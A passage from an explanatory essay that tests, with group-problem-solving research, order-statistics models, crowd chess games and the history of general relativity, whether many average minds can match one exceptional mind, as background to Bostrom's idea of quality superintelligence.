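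However, all three groups' scores were above the prediction. Lorge and Solomon suggested that members might be solving different parts of a puzzle, with one person seeing how to begin and another how to finish. On the river crossing with the husbands, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but no group did. Lorge and Solomon supposed that 15 percent of students could manage both stages, 15 percent only the beginning, 15 percent only the end and the rest neither. A random group of four would then succeed 61 percent of the time, close to the 60 percent that Shaw observed. They chose two of these percentages to fit the result, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible.

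The psychologist Ronald Hoppe later tested the formula by having people memorise material alone and in groups of two or three. The groups did better by about as much as the formula predicted, so he saw no need to assume that the members had stimulated one another.

### Why it matters whether people can recognise a right step

The same reasoning extends to problems with several steps. If the group can recognise each correct step and share it before going on to the next, its chance of solving a problem with *s* steps is [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]<sup>*s*</sup>, where *p* is now one person's chance of getting a single step right.

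If a problem has ten steps and a person has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right, someone working alone gets all ten right once in ten billion tries. If nobody can tell a right step from a wrong one, each member of a group has to continue from their own guesses, and a group of a hundred succeeds only about once in 100 million tries. If everyone can recognise each right step, they can all continue from it. The chance that at least one of the hundred finds a given step is then 99.997 percent, and the group completes all ten about 99.97 percent of the time.

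In intermediate cases, people can tell whether they are on the right track only after every second or fifth step.

| When people can recognise progress | 10 people | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1.4% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| After every two steps | 1 in 125,000 | 10% | almost 100% |
| After every five steps | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.9% |
| Only at the end | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

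For an even chance of success, a group needs 26 people if it can recognise every step, but about seven billion if it can recognise only the finished answer. The people's ability and the number of steps are the same in both cases. The problems that Bostrom thinks would need a quality advantage have no intermediate steps to check, so they belong in the bottom row of the table.

This difference depends on what psychologists call demonstrability, which is how easily people who did not find an answer can see that it is right once someone shows it to them. Patrick Laughlin and his colleague Alan Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986. The group needs a shared system for judging the answer, such as arithmetic, and enough information to reach it. Members who haven't solved the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has solved it needs the ability, time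 and motivation to explain it. When all four conditions hold, one member with the correct answer is enough for the group to get it right, a pattern researchers call "truth wins".

Demonstrability can't help if nobody can take one of the steps. If *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of people. If *p* is very small, adding people raises the chance almost in proportion to their number, but so would extra attempts by one person, if each attempt were independent of the earlier ones.

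### The best of many ideas

In Lorge and Solomon's formula, a person either finds the answer or doesn't, but ideas for a strategy or a design vary in quality. Miles built a simple model in which each person suggests one idea and the group keeps the best. The quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them score between 80 and 120.

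There is no simple exact formula for the expected quality of the best idea, but the writer Gwern Branwen compares several ways to calculate it in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. On average, the best of two ideas is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or 111 in Miles's model, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 standard deviations above, or 150. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of people, which grows very slowly. For a thousand people, it gives 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 165.

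The simulation in Miles's video gives lower figures of 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. These fit a spread of about 11, so he may have simulated a narrower curve than the one he described. Both sets of figures show the same diminishing returns as the group grows.

People who share an education and read the same papers tend to have similar ideas, so their ideas are not independent. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to get results for equally correlated quantities from those for independent ones. Each idea can be treated as the sum of a part everyone shares and a part that is the person's own. The shared part raises or lowers all the ideas together, so it adds nothing to the gain from choosing among them. If the correlation between any two people is *r*, the individual part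 accounts for only 1 − *r* of the variance, so the gain over 100 is multiplied by √(1 − *r*).

| People | Independent ideas | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 121 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 154 | 124 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 191 | 141 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people do no better than 56 independent ones. With 0.9, they do about as well as four.

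In the model, the best of a thousand independent ideas is usually one that a single person would have less than once in a thousand tries. But raising the best idea's average score from 165 to 200 takes about two million independent people, and raising it to 300 would take some ten trillion times the population of the Earth. A thinker whose typical idea scored 240 would usually beat the best suggestion of everybody alive. The model does not show whether any mind could be that much better.

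These results depend on the bell curve. Some human achievements are distributed much less evenly, with a few people far ahead of everyone else. Branwen also simulates a log-normal distribution, which is lopsided in this way, and finds that the best of 10,000 draws averages about 50 times the middle value. If scientific ideas were like that, searching through more people would help much more, though the gain would be smaller in a crowd of only average people.

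Miles also assumes that the group can tell which idea is best. If the group's judgement has only a correlation of *c* with true quality, the group keeps a share *c* of the expected gain. With a correlation of 0.5, the idea that a thousand people choose scores 132 on average instead of 165. Branwen's simulations suggest that, among a hundred candidates, the correlation has to be about 0.91 before the one that looks best has an even chance of being the best.

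Sometimes the members of a group can easily judge a result, but only after an expensive test. Anybody can see that a rocket has exploded, as Miles points out, but predicting the explosion from the blueprints takes nearly the same skill as designing a rocket that works. A group may also reject a good idea because it looks bad, as expert commentators nearly did with a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

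### What groups achieve in experiments

According to the models, groups should do well when members can recognise a right answer, but adding more members should soon help little. Donald Taylor and William Faust tested group size in 1952 with the game of twenty questions, in which players identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. They compared 15 individuals, 15 pairs and 15 groups of four. Both kinds of group needed fewer questions and less time than individuals. Groups of four failed less often than pairs, but were otherwise no better. Neither kind of group saved enough time to make up for its extra members, so individuals used the least total working time.

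The clearest case of groups beating their best members comes from code-breaking puzzles. In 2006 Laughlin and colleagues asked 760 students, working alone or in groups of two to five, to break a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, they proposed a sum in letters and received the answer in letters. They then guessed part of the code and found out whether they were right.

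When solving a code, groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone. According to the British Psychological Society, they also used more sophisticated equations, which can reveal more of the code at once. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also reports that groups of three outperformed pairs and the best individuals on puzzles that disguise numbers as letters.

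This is a real gain from working together. Lorge and Solomon's basic formula can't explain it, because the comparison already allows for the larger number of people. A member who sees a better equation can explain it in a sentence, and the others can check it by arithmetic, so demonstrability is about as high as it can be. However, the groups saved turns on a puzzle that individuals could also solve.

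Groups do less well when they have to discover a general rule. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), another study by Laughlin's team, compared groups of four with four people working separately. In the first experiment, the groups performed only as well as the second-best individual. With more time and more evidence, they matched the best. Very few of the hypotheses that emerged from group discussion, and that no member had proposed alone, were correct. This is some evidence against the idea that discussion regularly produces insights none of the members would have had, although working on a card puzzle for an hour or so is very different from developing a scientific theory.

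*The Task Space*, a much larger and broader study in the journal *Management Science*, gave 1,231 people 20 different tasks at three levels of difficulty. They worked alone or in groups of three or six. The researchers compared each group with the same number of people who had worked alone, to separate the effect of interaction from the effect of having more people.

Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual in 93 percent of the conditions, but better than the best individual in only 26 percent. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 percent better. Of the task features the researchers examined, the strongest predictor of how well groups did was demonstrability, or how easily people can tell whether an answer is right. Groups were good at unscrambling words and poor at moral reasoning. They also did well at making words out of letters but not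 at writing advertisements. Both tasks require creativity, but it is easier to agree on whether a word is valid than on whether an advertisement is good.

These are averages over tasks that differed in many ways at once, because the researchers could not vary one feature at a time. But an older result suggests the same pattern. According to AI Impacts, Robert Thorndike found in 1938 that groups outperformed individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

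Some groups may also be better than others at many kinds of task. In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues studied 699 people in groups of two to five, who solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, negotiated and made moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of two studies, a single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in scores. It was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking more equally.

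Later studies disagree about whether a single factor predicts how well a group does across different tasks. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single factor. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants and did find one. The way people worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Even if they are right, the factor compares groups with other groups, so a high score does not mean that a group can solve problems its best member cannot.

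### Does diversity beat ability?

A well-known mathematical argument gives more reason for optimism about ordinary people. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which contains a computer experiment and a theorem.

In the experiment, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value, and a solver tries to reach a point with a high value. Each solver has a short list of step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps reaches one. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped. Hong and Page compared teams of the ten best individual solvers with teams of ten random ones. In one version, the random teams averaged 94.5 and the teams of the best solvers averaged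 92.6. The best solvers had similar lists, so they tended to get stuck at the same points.

The theorem describes an extreme case of this effect. It assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, another can find an improvement, and that both teams are drawn from an enormous pool. The team of top performers then consists of many copies of the best solver, which all get stuck at the same points. The random team is varied enough that some member can make progress from any such point, so it always reaches the best answer.

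The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this argument in 2014 in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She considered the theorem trivial because its assumptions almost contain its conclusion. If a team is assumed to be able to improve on every imperfect answer, it will beat copies of one solver that can't. She also argued that the computer experiment showed the value of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this last point in 2019, with simulations in which diversity itself improved performance.

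Because the values on the circle are random, a solver learns nothing about one region from experience of the next, so the "best" solvers have little real expertise. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in 2019 that groups of the best performers could do better when neighbouring points had more similar values. Most real problems have some structure of this kind, which a skilled person can learn.

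The theorem's assumptions matter more to what ordinary people can achieve together than its comparison of the two teams does. It assumes that every solver can see the value of every point it examines, so demonstrability is perfect, and that somebody in the pool can always take the next step. A varied group can do impressive things when both conditions hold, but they might not hold for Bostrom's examples of problems that need a quality advantage. The narrower practical lesson is that if a group's members all get stuck in the same place, adding more people like them won't help, but adding somebody different might.

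### Two chess games against the world

Chess offers a test on a larger scale. A move is a single decision that a crowd can't divide up, and its quality may not become clear until many moves later. In 1999 Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries did. Kasparov played white, and the World team had 24 hours to discuss and vote on each of its moves.

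The crowd had a lot of expert help. Microsoft, which hosted the game, appointed four strong young players to recommend moves: Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz. Krush, who was 15, published especially detailed analysis and discussed it with other participants, including strong players who had no official role. The voters followed her recommendations for most of the game. Anyone could also use a chess program to check a line of play.

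Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had put more effort into the game than into any other. The World had reached a difficult endgame in which one mistake could be decisive. Late in the game, one of Krush's recommendations did not reach voters in time, and they chose a move that lost quickly, though the position may already have been lost. The World also had to discuss its plans on a public message board, where Kasparov could read them.

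Miles cites the game as an example of a crowd failing to combine its intelligence into something far above the human level. The result fits that view, but it's also evidence of how much a crowd can gain. Most of the voters would have lost to Kasparov within a few dozen moves. They played better largely because they had a system for finding and explaining good suggestions, many of which came from a few experts. The game therefore can't show how well 50,000 average players would have done on their own.

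In a second game, a team called the World forced a draw against Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player and a former world champion, after 32 moves and about six weeks. The game began in April 2025 on the website Chess.com, and the team grew to more than 143,000 people. Carlsen had the white pieces, each side had 24 hours for a move, and the team chose its moves by vote. They played freestyle chess, which starts with the back-row pieces in a shuffled order, so neither side could rely on memorised openings.

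The team could again discuss its moves, and strong players could join and influence the others. Chess.com doesn't normally allow players to use chess programs, but no one could be sure that all 143,000 people complied. By 2025 an ordinary phone could run a program much stronger than Carlsen, so even a little help from one might have affected the vote.

A draw against Carlsen is far beyond what a typical member of that team could expect alone. It shows that a crowd with time, discussion and an unknown amount of expert help can sometimes draw with the best human player, but not that it can outplay him. Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000 on the same site the year before. Carlsen thought his opponents had played soundly but avoided the more adventurous options. They secured the draw by checking his king repeatedly until the same position had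 occurred three times, and any competent player could see that this method was correct.

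## Would ten thousand average physicists have found general relativity?

AISafety.info's claim about ten thousand average physicists is harder to test than a crowd's skill at chess, because physicists now learn general relativity as students. The best evidence is the history of how Einstein found the theory, which historians know in unusual detail because many of his notes and letters survive.

In Newton's theory of gravity, the Sun pulls on the Earth with a force. In general relativity, the Sun curves spacetime (space and time combined), and the Earth follows the straightest path it can through it.

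### From falling bodies to curved spacetime

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. Few physicists saw this as a serious problem. The historian of physics John Norton explains in *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories of Gravitation* (2005) that Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski both proposed small corrections to Newton's law. Minkowski calculated that his correction would change the planets' orbits too little for astronomers to test it.

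In 1907, while writing a review article on relativity, Einstein tried correcting Newton's law of gravity and disliked the result. In the most obvious version, a body moving sideways at speed *v* falls with only 1 − *v*²/*c*² times the normal acceleration, where *c* is the speed of light. A hot gas would then fall more slowly than a cold one because its molecules move faster. For molecules moving at 500 metres a second, the difference is about three parts in a trillion, far too small to measure, but it contradicted Galileo's principle that all bodies fall alike.

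In Newton's theory, everything falls at the same rate because of a coincidence. A body's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The two are always equal, so they cancel out. Einstein suspected a deeper reason. He realised that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight, and that anything falling with him would seem to hover beside him. An astronaut in an accelerating rocket far from any planet would feel pressed to the floor as if by gravity. Einstein assumed that no experiment could distinguish steady acceleration from a uniform gravitational field, and later called this the equivalence principle.

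The assumption let him work out some effects of gravity from the simpler case of acceleration. He concluded that gravity slows clocks and bends light. By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, but it violated the conservation of momentum. According to Norton's *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (2020), he repaired it only by restricting the equivalence principle to infinitely small fields.

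By then Einstein thought that gravity must be part of the structure of spacetime, but he didn't know the mathematics of curved spaces. In 1912 he moved back to Zurich, where his former classmate Marcel Grossmann worked as a mathematician. "You must help me, or else I'll go crazy," he told Grossmann, according to later recollections.

On a flat sheet of paper, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between two nearby points. On a curved surface, the rule for distances varies from place to place. In four-dimensional spacetime, the rule is specified by ten numbers at each point, which together form the metric. Einstein and Grossmann needed field equations, which determine the metric from the matter present. The equations had to agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak and unchanging, and conserve energy and momentum. Einstein also wanted them to keep the same form in every coordinate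 system (every way of labelling points in space and time), because he thought this would make all motion relative.

### Three years with the wrong equations

Einstein nearly succeeded that winter. In a notebook from 1912–13, he wrote down a standard measure of curvature next to Grossmann's name and labelled part of it "probable gravitation tensor". He published the equations based on that part in early November 1915. In *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011), the physicist Norbert Straumann judges that Einstein narrowly missed the final theory and lost about three years.

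*Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) points out that the notebook contains equations without explanations. Historians therefore have to make educated guesses about Einstein's reasons. In *Arch and scaffold* (2015), the historians of science Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn trace the mistake to his use of coordinates. To compare his equations with Newton's, Einstein had to pick convenient coordinates. Physicists today pick whichever coordinates suit a problem, but he treated his choice as a permanent part of the theory. With that restriction, the equations no longer seemed to work for a rotating observer, so he gave them up.

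In June 1913, Einstein and Grossmann published different field equations, which held only in a limited range of coordinate systems. Historians call this the *Entwurf* theory, from the German word for "draft" in the paper's title. It had all the basic mathematics of general relativity except the correct field equations.

Einstein tested an early version of the theory on the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the other planets accounts for all but about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein did the calculation with Michele Besso, an engineer and close friend. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and the formula squares the mass. With the right mass, this version of the theory gives 18 arcseconds.

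Einstein didn't publish this result and kept working on the theory. Janssen and Renn call his decision "perfectly rational" in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021). A prediction of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, but explaining less than half of the discrepancy was only disappointing. Einstein also argued, wrongly, that equations valid in all coordinate systems could not determine the gravitational field uniquely, which made the limits of his own equations look like a strength.

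### November 1915

Einstein lost confidence in his theory in the autumn of 1915. In September he found that it failed for rotating observers after all. He asked the young astronomer Erwin Freundlich for help, as "a fellow human being with unspoiled brain matter", but Freundlich couldn't find the problem. In October Einstein discovered a mistake in the argument that had seemed to single out his equations.

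Einstein kept most of the mathematical framework he had built for the 1913 theory, but changed his definition of the gravitational field. This gave him the equations he had rejected three years earlier, and the framework now helped him show that they were consistent with the conservation of energy and momentum. Janssen and Renn think physical reasoning led him back to these equations, though they accept that he may have returned to the mathematics first.

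He presented the results to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on four consecutive Thursdays. The paper of 4 November contained the rediscovered equations, which held in many more coordinate systems than the old ones. A week later he extended them to all coordinate systems, but only by assuming that all matter consisted of electromagnetic and gravitational fields. On 18 November he showed that the new theory gave the full 43 arcseconds for Mercury. On 25 November he replaced the assumption about matter with one extra term, which completed the field equations:

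*G<sub>im</sub>* = −*κ*(*T<sub>im</sub>* − ½*g<sub>im</sub>T*)

Here *G<sub>im</sub>* measures the curvature of spacetime, *T<sub>im</sub>* describes the energy and momentum of matter, *g<sub>im</sub>* is the metric and *κ* is a constant. *T* is a single number calculated from *T<sub>im</sub>*, and Einstein added the term containing it last. The subscripts stand for directions in space and time, so the line is shorthand for ten equations.

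### Why more physicists might not have been enough

Many discoveries in physics begin with measurements that existing theories can't explain. Norton contrasts general relativity with special relativity, which Einstein could extract from decades of results on electricity and magnetism. For general relativity, the most important observation was that all bodies fall at the same rate, which physicists had known for centuries. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) also notes that the theory's characteristic phenomena were unknown in 1915. Mercury's orbit was a known puzzle, but it did not show that spacetime was curved.

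Somebody therefore had to decide that the problem was worth years of work. When the physicists Max Planck and Walther Nernst came to Zurich in 1913 to offer Einstein a job in Berlin, they were mainly interested in what he could do for quantum physics. Most leading scientists in Berlin ignored the *Entwurf* theory. The physicist Naresh Dadhich argues in *Understanding General Relativity after 100 years* (2016) that somebody else would have found special relativity within a year or two, but that nobody would have wanted a new theory of gravity until astronomers discovered quasars in the 1960s. That date is his opinion, and he doesn't consider how theorists might have reached the same equations before then.

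AISafety.info's ten thousand physicists have an advantage here, because they are already trying to invent the theory. But if they had been told only to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they might have stopped at a correction like Poincaré's or Minkowski's. Einstein rejected all such theories in 1907 on what Norton calls "the slenderest of grounds", and physicists soon found versions that avoided his objection, so a sensible majority could easily have voted against him.

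The crowd would also have had trouble recognising progress. Einstein discarded nearly correct equations because they seemed to fail, then kept incorrect ones for more than two years. In the step-by-step model of group problem-solving, a group that can't tell right steps from wrong ones gains little from extra members. Some of Einstein's reasons for going in the right direction were also bad. He wanted a theory that made all motion relative, which general relativity doesn't do, and he eventually abandoned the idea that distant matter fully determines a body's inertia. In *'No Success Like Failure . . .'*, Janssen attributes Einstein's success partly to his willingness to compromise these philosophical aims when they conflicted with sound physics.

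### Finding a theory with little evidence

In his essay *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that a good enough thinker can pick out the right theory with far less evidence than scientists usually want. Much of the evidence for a theory is needed just to single it out from the alternatives. If there are a million possible theories, all equally likely, it takes about 20 bits of evidence to give the right one an even chance of being true, but fewer than seven more to make it 99 percent certain. So someone with good reasons to consider that particular theory must already have most of the evidence for it.

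Yudkowsky thinks Einstein got this evidence from the other laws of physics. By studying what they had in common, Einstein learned what a new law was likely to look like, which ruled out most possibilities. Yudkowsky imagines an alternate Earth where physicists instead keep Newton's theory and add corrections as new observations come in, first for Mercury and later for clocks on aeroplanes. Eventually somebody combines the corrections into Einstein's equations. People there insist that nobody could have found the theory without all those measurements.

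Some of the essay's history is wrong. Einstein tested his 1913 theory on Mercury's orbit, and he later named its result of 18 arcseconds among his reasons for giving the theory up. Yudkowsky believed that Einstein used the orbit only to check the finished theory, and that Einstein made no mistakes that needed more data to correct. The example still supports Yudkowsky's main point, because one number about one planet is very little evidence for a new theory of space and time. But it took Einstein eight years and one failed theory, so the essay makes his reasoning look much more reliable than it was.

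### What other people contributed

Einstein had a lot of help. *History: Einstein was no lone genius* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) describes how less famous colleagues provided parts of the theory. Grossmann found the mathematics, and *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (Sauer, 2013) reviews his role in the 1913 theory in detail. Friedrich Kottler, a young physicist in Vienna, had extended the description of energy and momentum to curved spacetime. Adriaan Fokker, another young physicist, helped Einstein understand the structure of his theory. Freundlich supplied the data on Mercury.

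Besso's work on Mercury would have justified making him a co-author of the November 1915 paper, according to Janssen's *Einstein and Besso*, but Einstein didn't even thank him in it. When the mathematician David Hilbert congratulated Einstein on calculating so fast, Einstein didn't mention that he and Besso had done very similar calculations two years before.

Besso's objections are also the best evidence that a crowd could have saved time. In August 1913 he warned Einstein that the *Entwurf* theory failed for rotating observers, but Einstein took no notice until he found the same problem himself two years later. Besso also suggested an answer to the argument against equations valid in all coordinate systems, and Einstein adopted a similar answer after November 1915. A group that took such objections seriously might have abandoned the *Entwurf* theory much sooner, though it would still have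 needed someone to come up with a better theory.

*Book Review* (2008), which discusses a four-volume history of general relativity, finds that Einstein mostly applied the standard principles and methods of his time. He differed from other physicists mainly in the importance he gave to the equivalence principle, and in his persistence with it. Ten thousand trained physicists would have known most of the methods, but they might not have given the principle the same importance or kept to it for eight years.

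### Hilbert, Abraham and Nordström

Hilbert came closest to finding the field equations independently. He became interested when Einstein lectured in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and he presented his own equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein's final paper. Hilbert seemed to have found them first until the late 1990s, when historians discovered the page proofs of his paper. In the proofs, his theory was still restricted to certain coordinate systems, a restriction he removed before the paper came out in March 1916.

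By the summer of 1915, someone other than Einstein could get very close to general relativity within months, as Hilbert did. But Hilbert was one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, and he started from a problem and a framework that Einstein had spent years developing.

Other physicists were working on gravity. The German physicist Max Abraham, inspired by Einstein's early papers, produced a theory that the University of Helsinki describes as neither relativistic nor consistent. Gunnar Nordström, a young Finnish physicist, had more success from 1912 with a cautious theory that kept the flat spacetime of special relativity and described gravity by a single number at each point. The editors of the *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* consider it a serious competitor to the *Entwurf* theory, which had no support from observation.

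Nordström's theory also led to curved spacetime. It conserved energy only if gravity changed the length of rods and the rate of clocks, so nobody could measure the flat spacetime it assumed. In 1914 Einstein and Fokker rewrote it as a theory of curved spacetime, with a field equation that resembles those of general relativity. The theory was still wrong, since it predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift 7 arcseconds per century in the wrong direction and that gravity would not bend light. But a physicist who followed the cautious route could have reached the central idea of general relativity.

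In the original 1992 version of his paper, Norton asked what would have happened without Einstein, and concluded that nobody can know whether physicists would have made this connection quickly. Nordström was not working independently, because Einstein repeatedly pressed him to face the consequences of his own theory and supplied some of its decisive ideas.

### The record of multiple discovery

People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that such advances depend mainly on the state of knowledge, and that somebody will make them once the necessary parts are available.

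The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought a great scientist was someone who made many discoveries that different people would otherwise have made separately. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, shared at least 32 discoveries with a total of 30 other people, some of them far less eminent than he was. On this view, a large enough group of lesser scientists can replace a genius.

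A single discoverer also doesn't prove that nobody else could have made the discovery. The historian Derek Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, about 368 apples are untouched, 368 are touched by one person and 264 by two or more. Three times as many apples are touched by two people as by three, which is close to the ratio in Merton's data. More than half of the touched apples are touched by only one person, even though everyone could reach all of them.

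However, Price's model treats every discovery as equally easy. A list of multiple discoveries also contains no information about discoveries nobody has made, and most of the people on such lists were well above average. Special relativity fits the pattern of multiple discovery, because Poincaré and Hendrik Lorentz had most of its parts before 1905, but only the final step of general relativity had two people working on it at once.

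### The later route from particle physics

Physicists eventually derived Einstein's equations in another way, as the philosopher of physics J. Brian Pitts describes in *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019). In the 1930s, physicists began to classify all the kinds of field that special relativity allows, partly by a property called spin. Gravity in Nordström's theory is a spin-0 field, and electromagnetism is a spin-1 field. In 1939, Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli noticed that, for weak gravity in empty space, Einstein's equations are those of a spin-2 field whose particles have no mass.

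Between the 1950s and the 1970s, Suraj Gupta, Robert Kraichnan, Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg, Stanley Deser and others showed how to get from there to the full theory. A spin-0 field like Nordström's doesn't bend light, so the bending of light points to spin 2. The field must also be stable, which rules out negative energies and almost completely fixes the equations for weak gravity. Its source must be the total energy and momentum, including the gravitational field's own, so gravity produces more gravity. When physicists include this effect consistently, the flat spacetime they started with disappears from the equations, leaving Einstein's theory.

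This argument doesn't depend on the thought experiment of a falling man or on the belief that all motion is relative. Pitts thinks it completes the more ordinary physical reasoning behind the *Entwurf* theory, which was closer to a sound derivation than historians realised. But these physicists already knew the answer they were looking for. They also knew that gravity bends light, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington had confirmed in 1919 by testing Einstein's prediction. Without Einstein, someone would have needed another reason to look for the effect or would have had to find it by accident.

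### Never, later, or only with an exceptional member

AISafety.info's claim could mean that ten thousand average physicists would never have found general relativity, that they would have found it decades later, or that they would have needed at least one exceptional physicist among them.

The claim that the crowd would never have found general relativity is the hardest to defend. Nordström's cautious approach led to curved spacetime within two years, though with Einstein's help, and particle physicists later found a route to the theory that didn't depend on Einstein's unusual reasons. Better clocks and telescopes would also have revealed more and more errors in Newton's theory. To fail forever, the crowd would have had to miss all of these opportunities.

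A delay of decades is much more plausible, although nobody can say how many. The theory of spin-2 fields dates from 1939 and the full derivations from the 1950s onwards, which fits a delay of roughly 25 to 50 years if physicists without Einstein's answer could have done the same work as quickly. Dadhich's guess of the 1960s falls in the same range. But if the crowd would have succeeded with more time, Einstein's advantage was a very large saving of time rather than a quality advantage in the strict sense, which requires that extra people and extra time both fail.

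The history is consistent with the view that finding general relativity required an exceptional physicist, but doesn't prove it. Einstein, Hilbert, Feynman and Weinberg were all exceptional, and no group made up only of average physicists ever tried the problem, so we can't tell from history whether one would have succeeded. Any real group of ten thousand physicists would probably include several who were far above average.

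We also don't know which abilities an exceptional member would need. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky suggests that Einstein stood out from other brilliant people because he chose an important problem, found a good approach and persisted for years. In *Einstein's Speed*, he guesses that one person in a million has enough raw intelligence to be a world-class genius, which would have meant at least 6,000 potential Einsteins were alive when he wrote it. One reader objected that Einstein's genius may have consisted of choosing the right problem and recovering from wrong turns. Either way, a crowd could copy his persistence more easily than his judgement about which unpromising idea to pursue.

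Einstein was also human, and he relied on a group of other people. The example therefore illustrates a gap between average and exceptional people, and an AI system that matched him would still be within the human range. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would have to be far more capable than even Einstein, and the discovery of general relativity provides no evidence about whether such a mind is possible.

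## What it means to think at a higher level

Bostrom imagines a mind far more capable than Einstein's, but if all thinking is a kind of computation, a "higher level" of thought may just be more computation. The quality of thought would then be a matter of speed and memory.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

Bostrom argues that quality of thought is separate from speed and numbers by comparing normal people with animals and with people who can't recognise a tune. These comparisons are good evidence that speed and numbers don't explain every difference between minds. But both are with minds that can do less than a normal person's, so they can't show how far quality could rise above the human level.

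Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, drew a similar distinction before Bostrom did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a mind of human quality that only runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than that, though he found it hard to say precisely what. To explain the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He added that the dog's mind might do better if it were cleverly rewired first.

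Nobody can do the experiment, but the fast dog would probably fail, because a dog has no language in which to record a conclusion and build on it later. Its thousandth year of thought would start from much the same place as its second. A person with a thousand years could keep notes, invent a notation and correct old mistakes, but a dog would need a different way of thinking to do this, and more time would not give it one.

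A sceptic can accept this and still deny that any level of thought is higher than ours. Perhaps language, writing and mathematics form a threshold, and any mind that has crossed it can eventually follow any line of thought. The step from dog to human crosses that threshold, so it might be the last of its kind. Even the people who can't recognise tunes fit this view to some extent, because they could slowly identify a melody by measuring the pitch of each note with an instrument and comparing the results with a written score.

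### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has long argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale that runs from mice through chimpanzees to people, he puts the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point, because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement. Complex biological machinery depends on many genes working together, and each parent passes on only half of their genes, so such machinery lasts only if nearly everyone in the species has it. People can therefore differ in small adjustments, but not in basic design. If he is right, we have no reason to expect the best possible mind to be close to Einstein's.

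A small difference in ability can produce a huge difference in results when the remaining problems are the ones that defeated everybody else. Einstein contributed enormously more to physics than an average physicist did, but that doesn't show that he was enormously more able. A high jumper who can clear 2.40 metres gets over a bar at 2.39 that always stops a jumper whose best is 2.38, although their best jumps differ by less than one percent. Einstein was also lucky to start work when physics had important problems that somebody could solve.

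However, there is no agreed unit of intelligence, so a gap that is tiny when we compare brain designs is vast when we compare discoveries. *Superintelligence 5* similarly points out that nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. For forecasting AI, the important question is how much more a mind could do if its design were slightly better than Einstein's. Yudkowsky's picture suggests that it could do a great deal more, but doesn't establish this.

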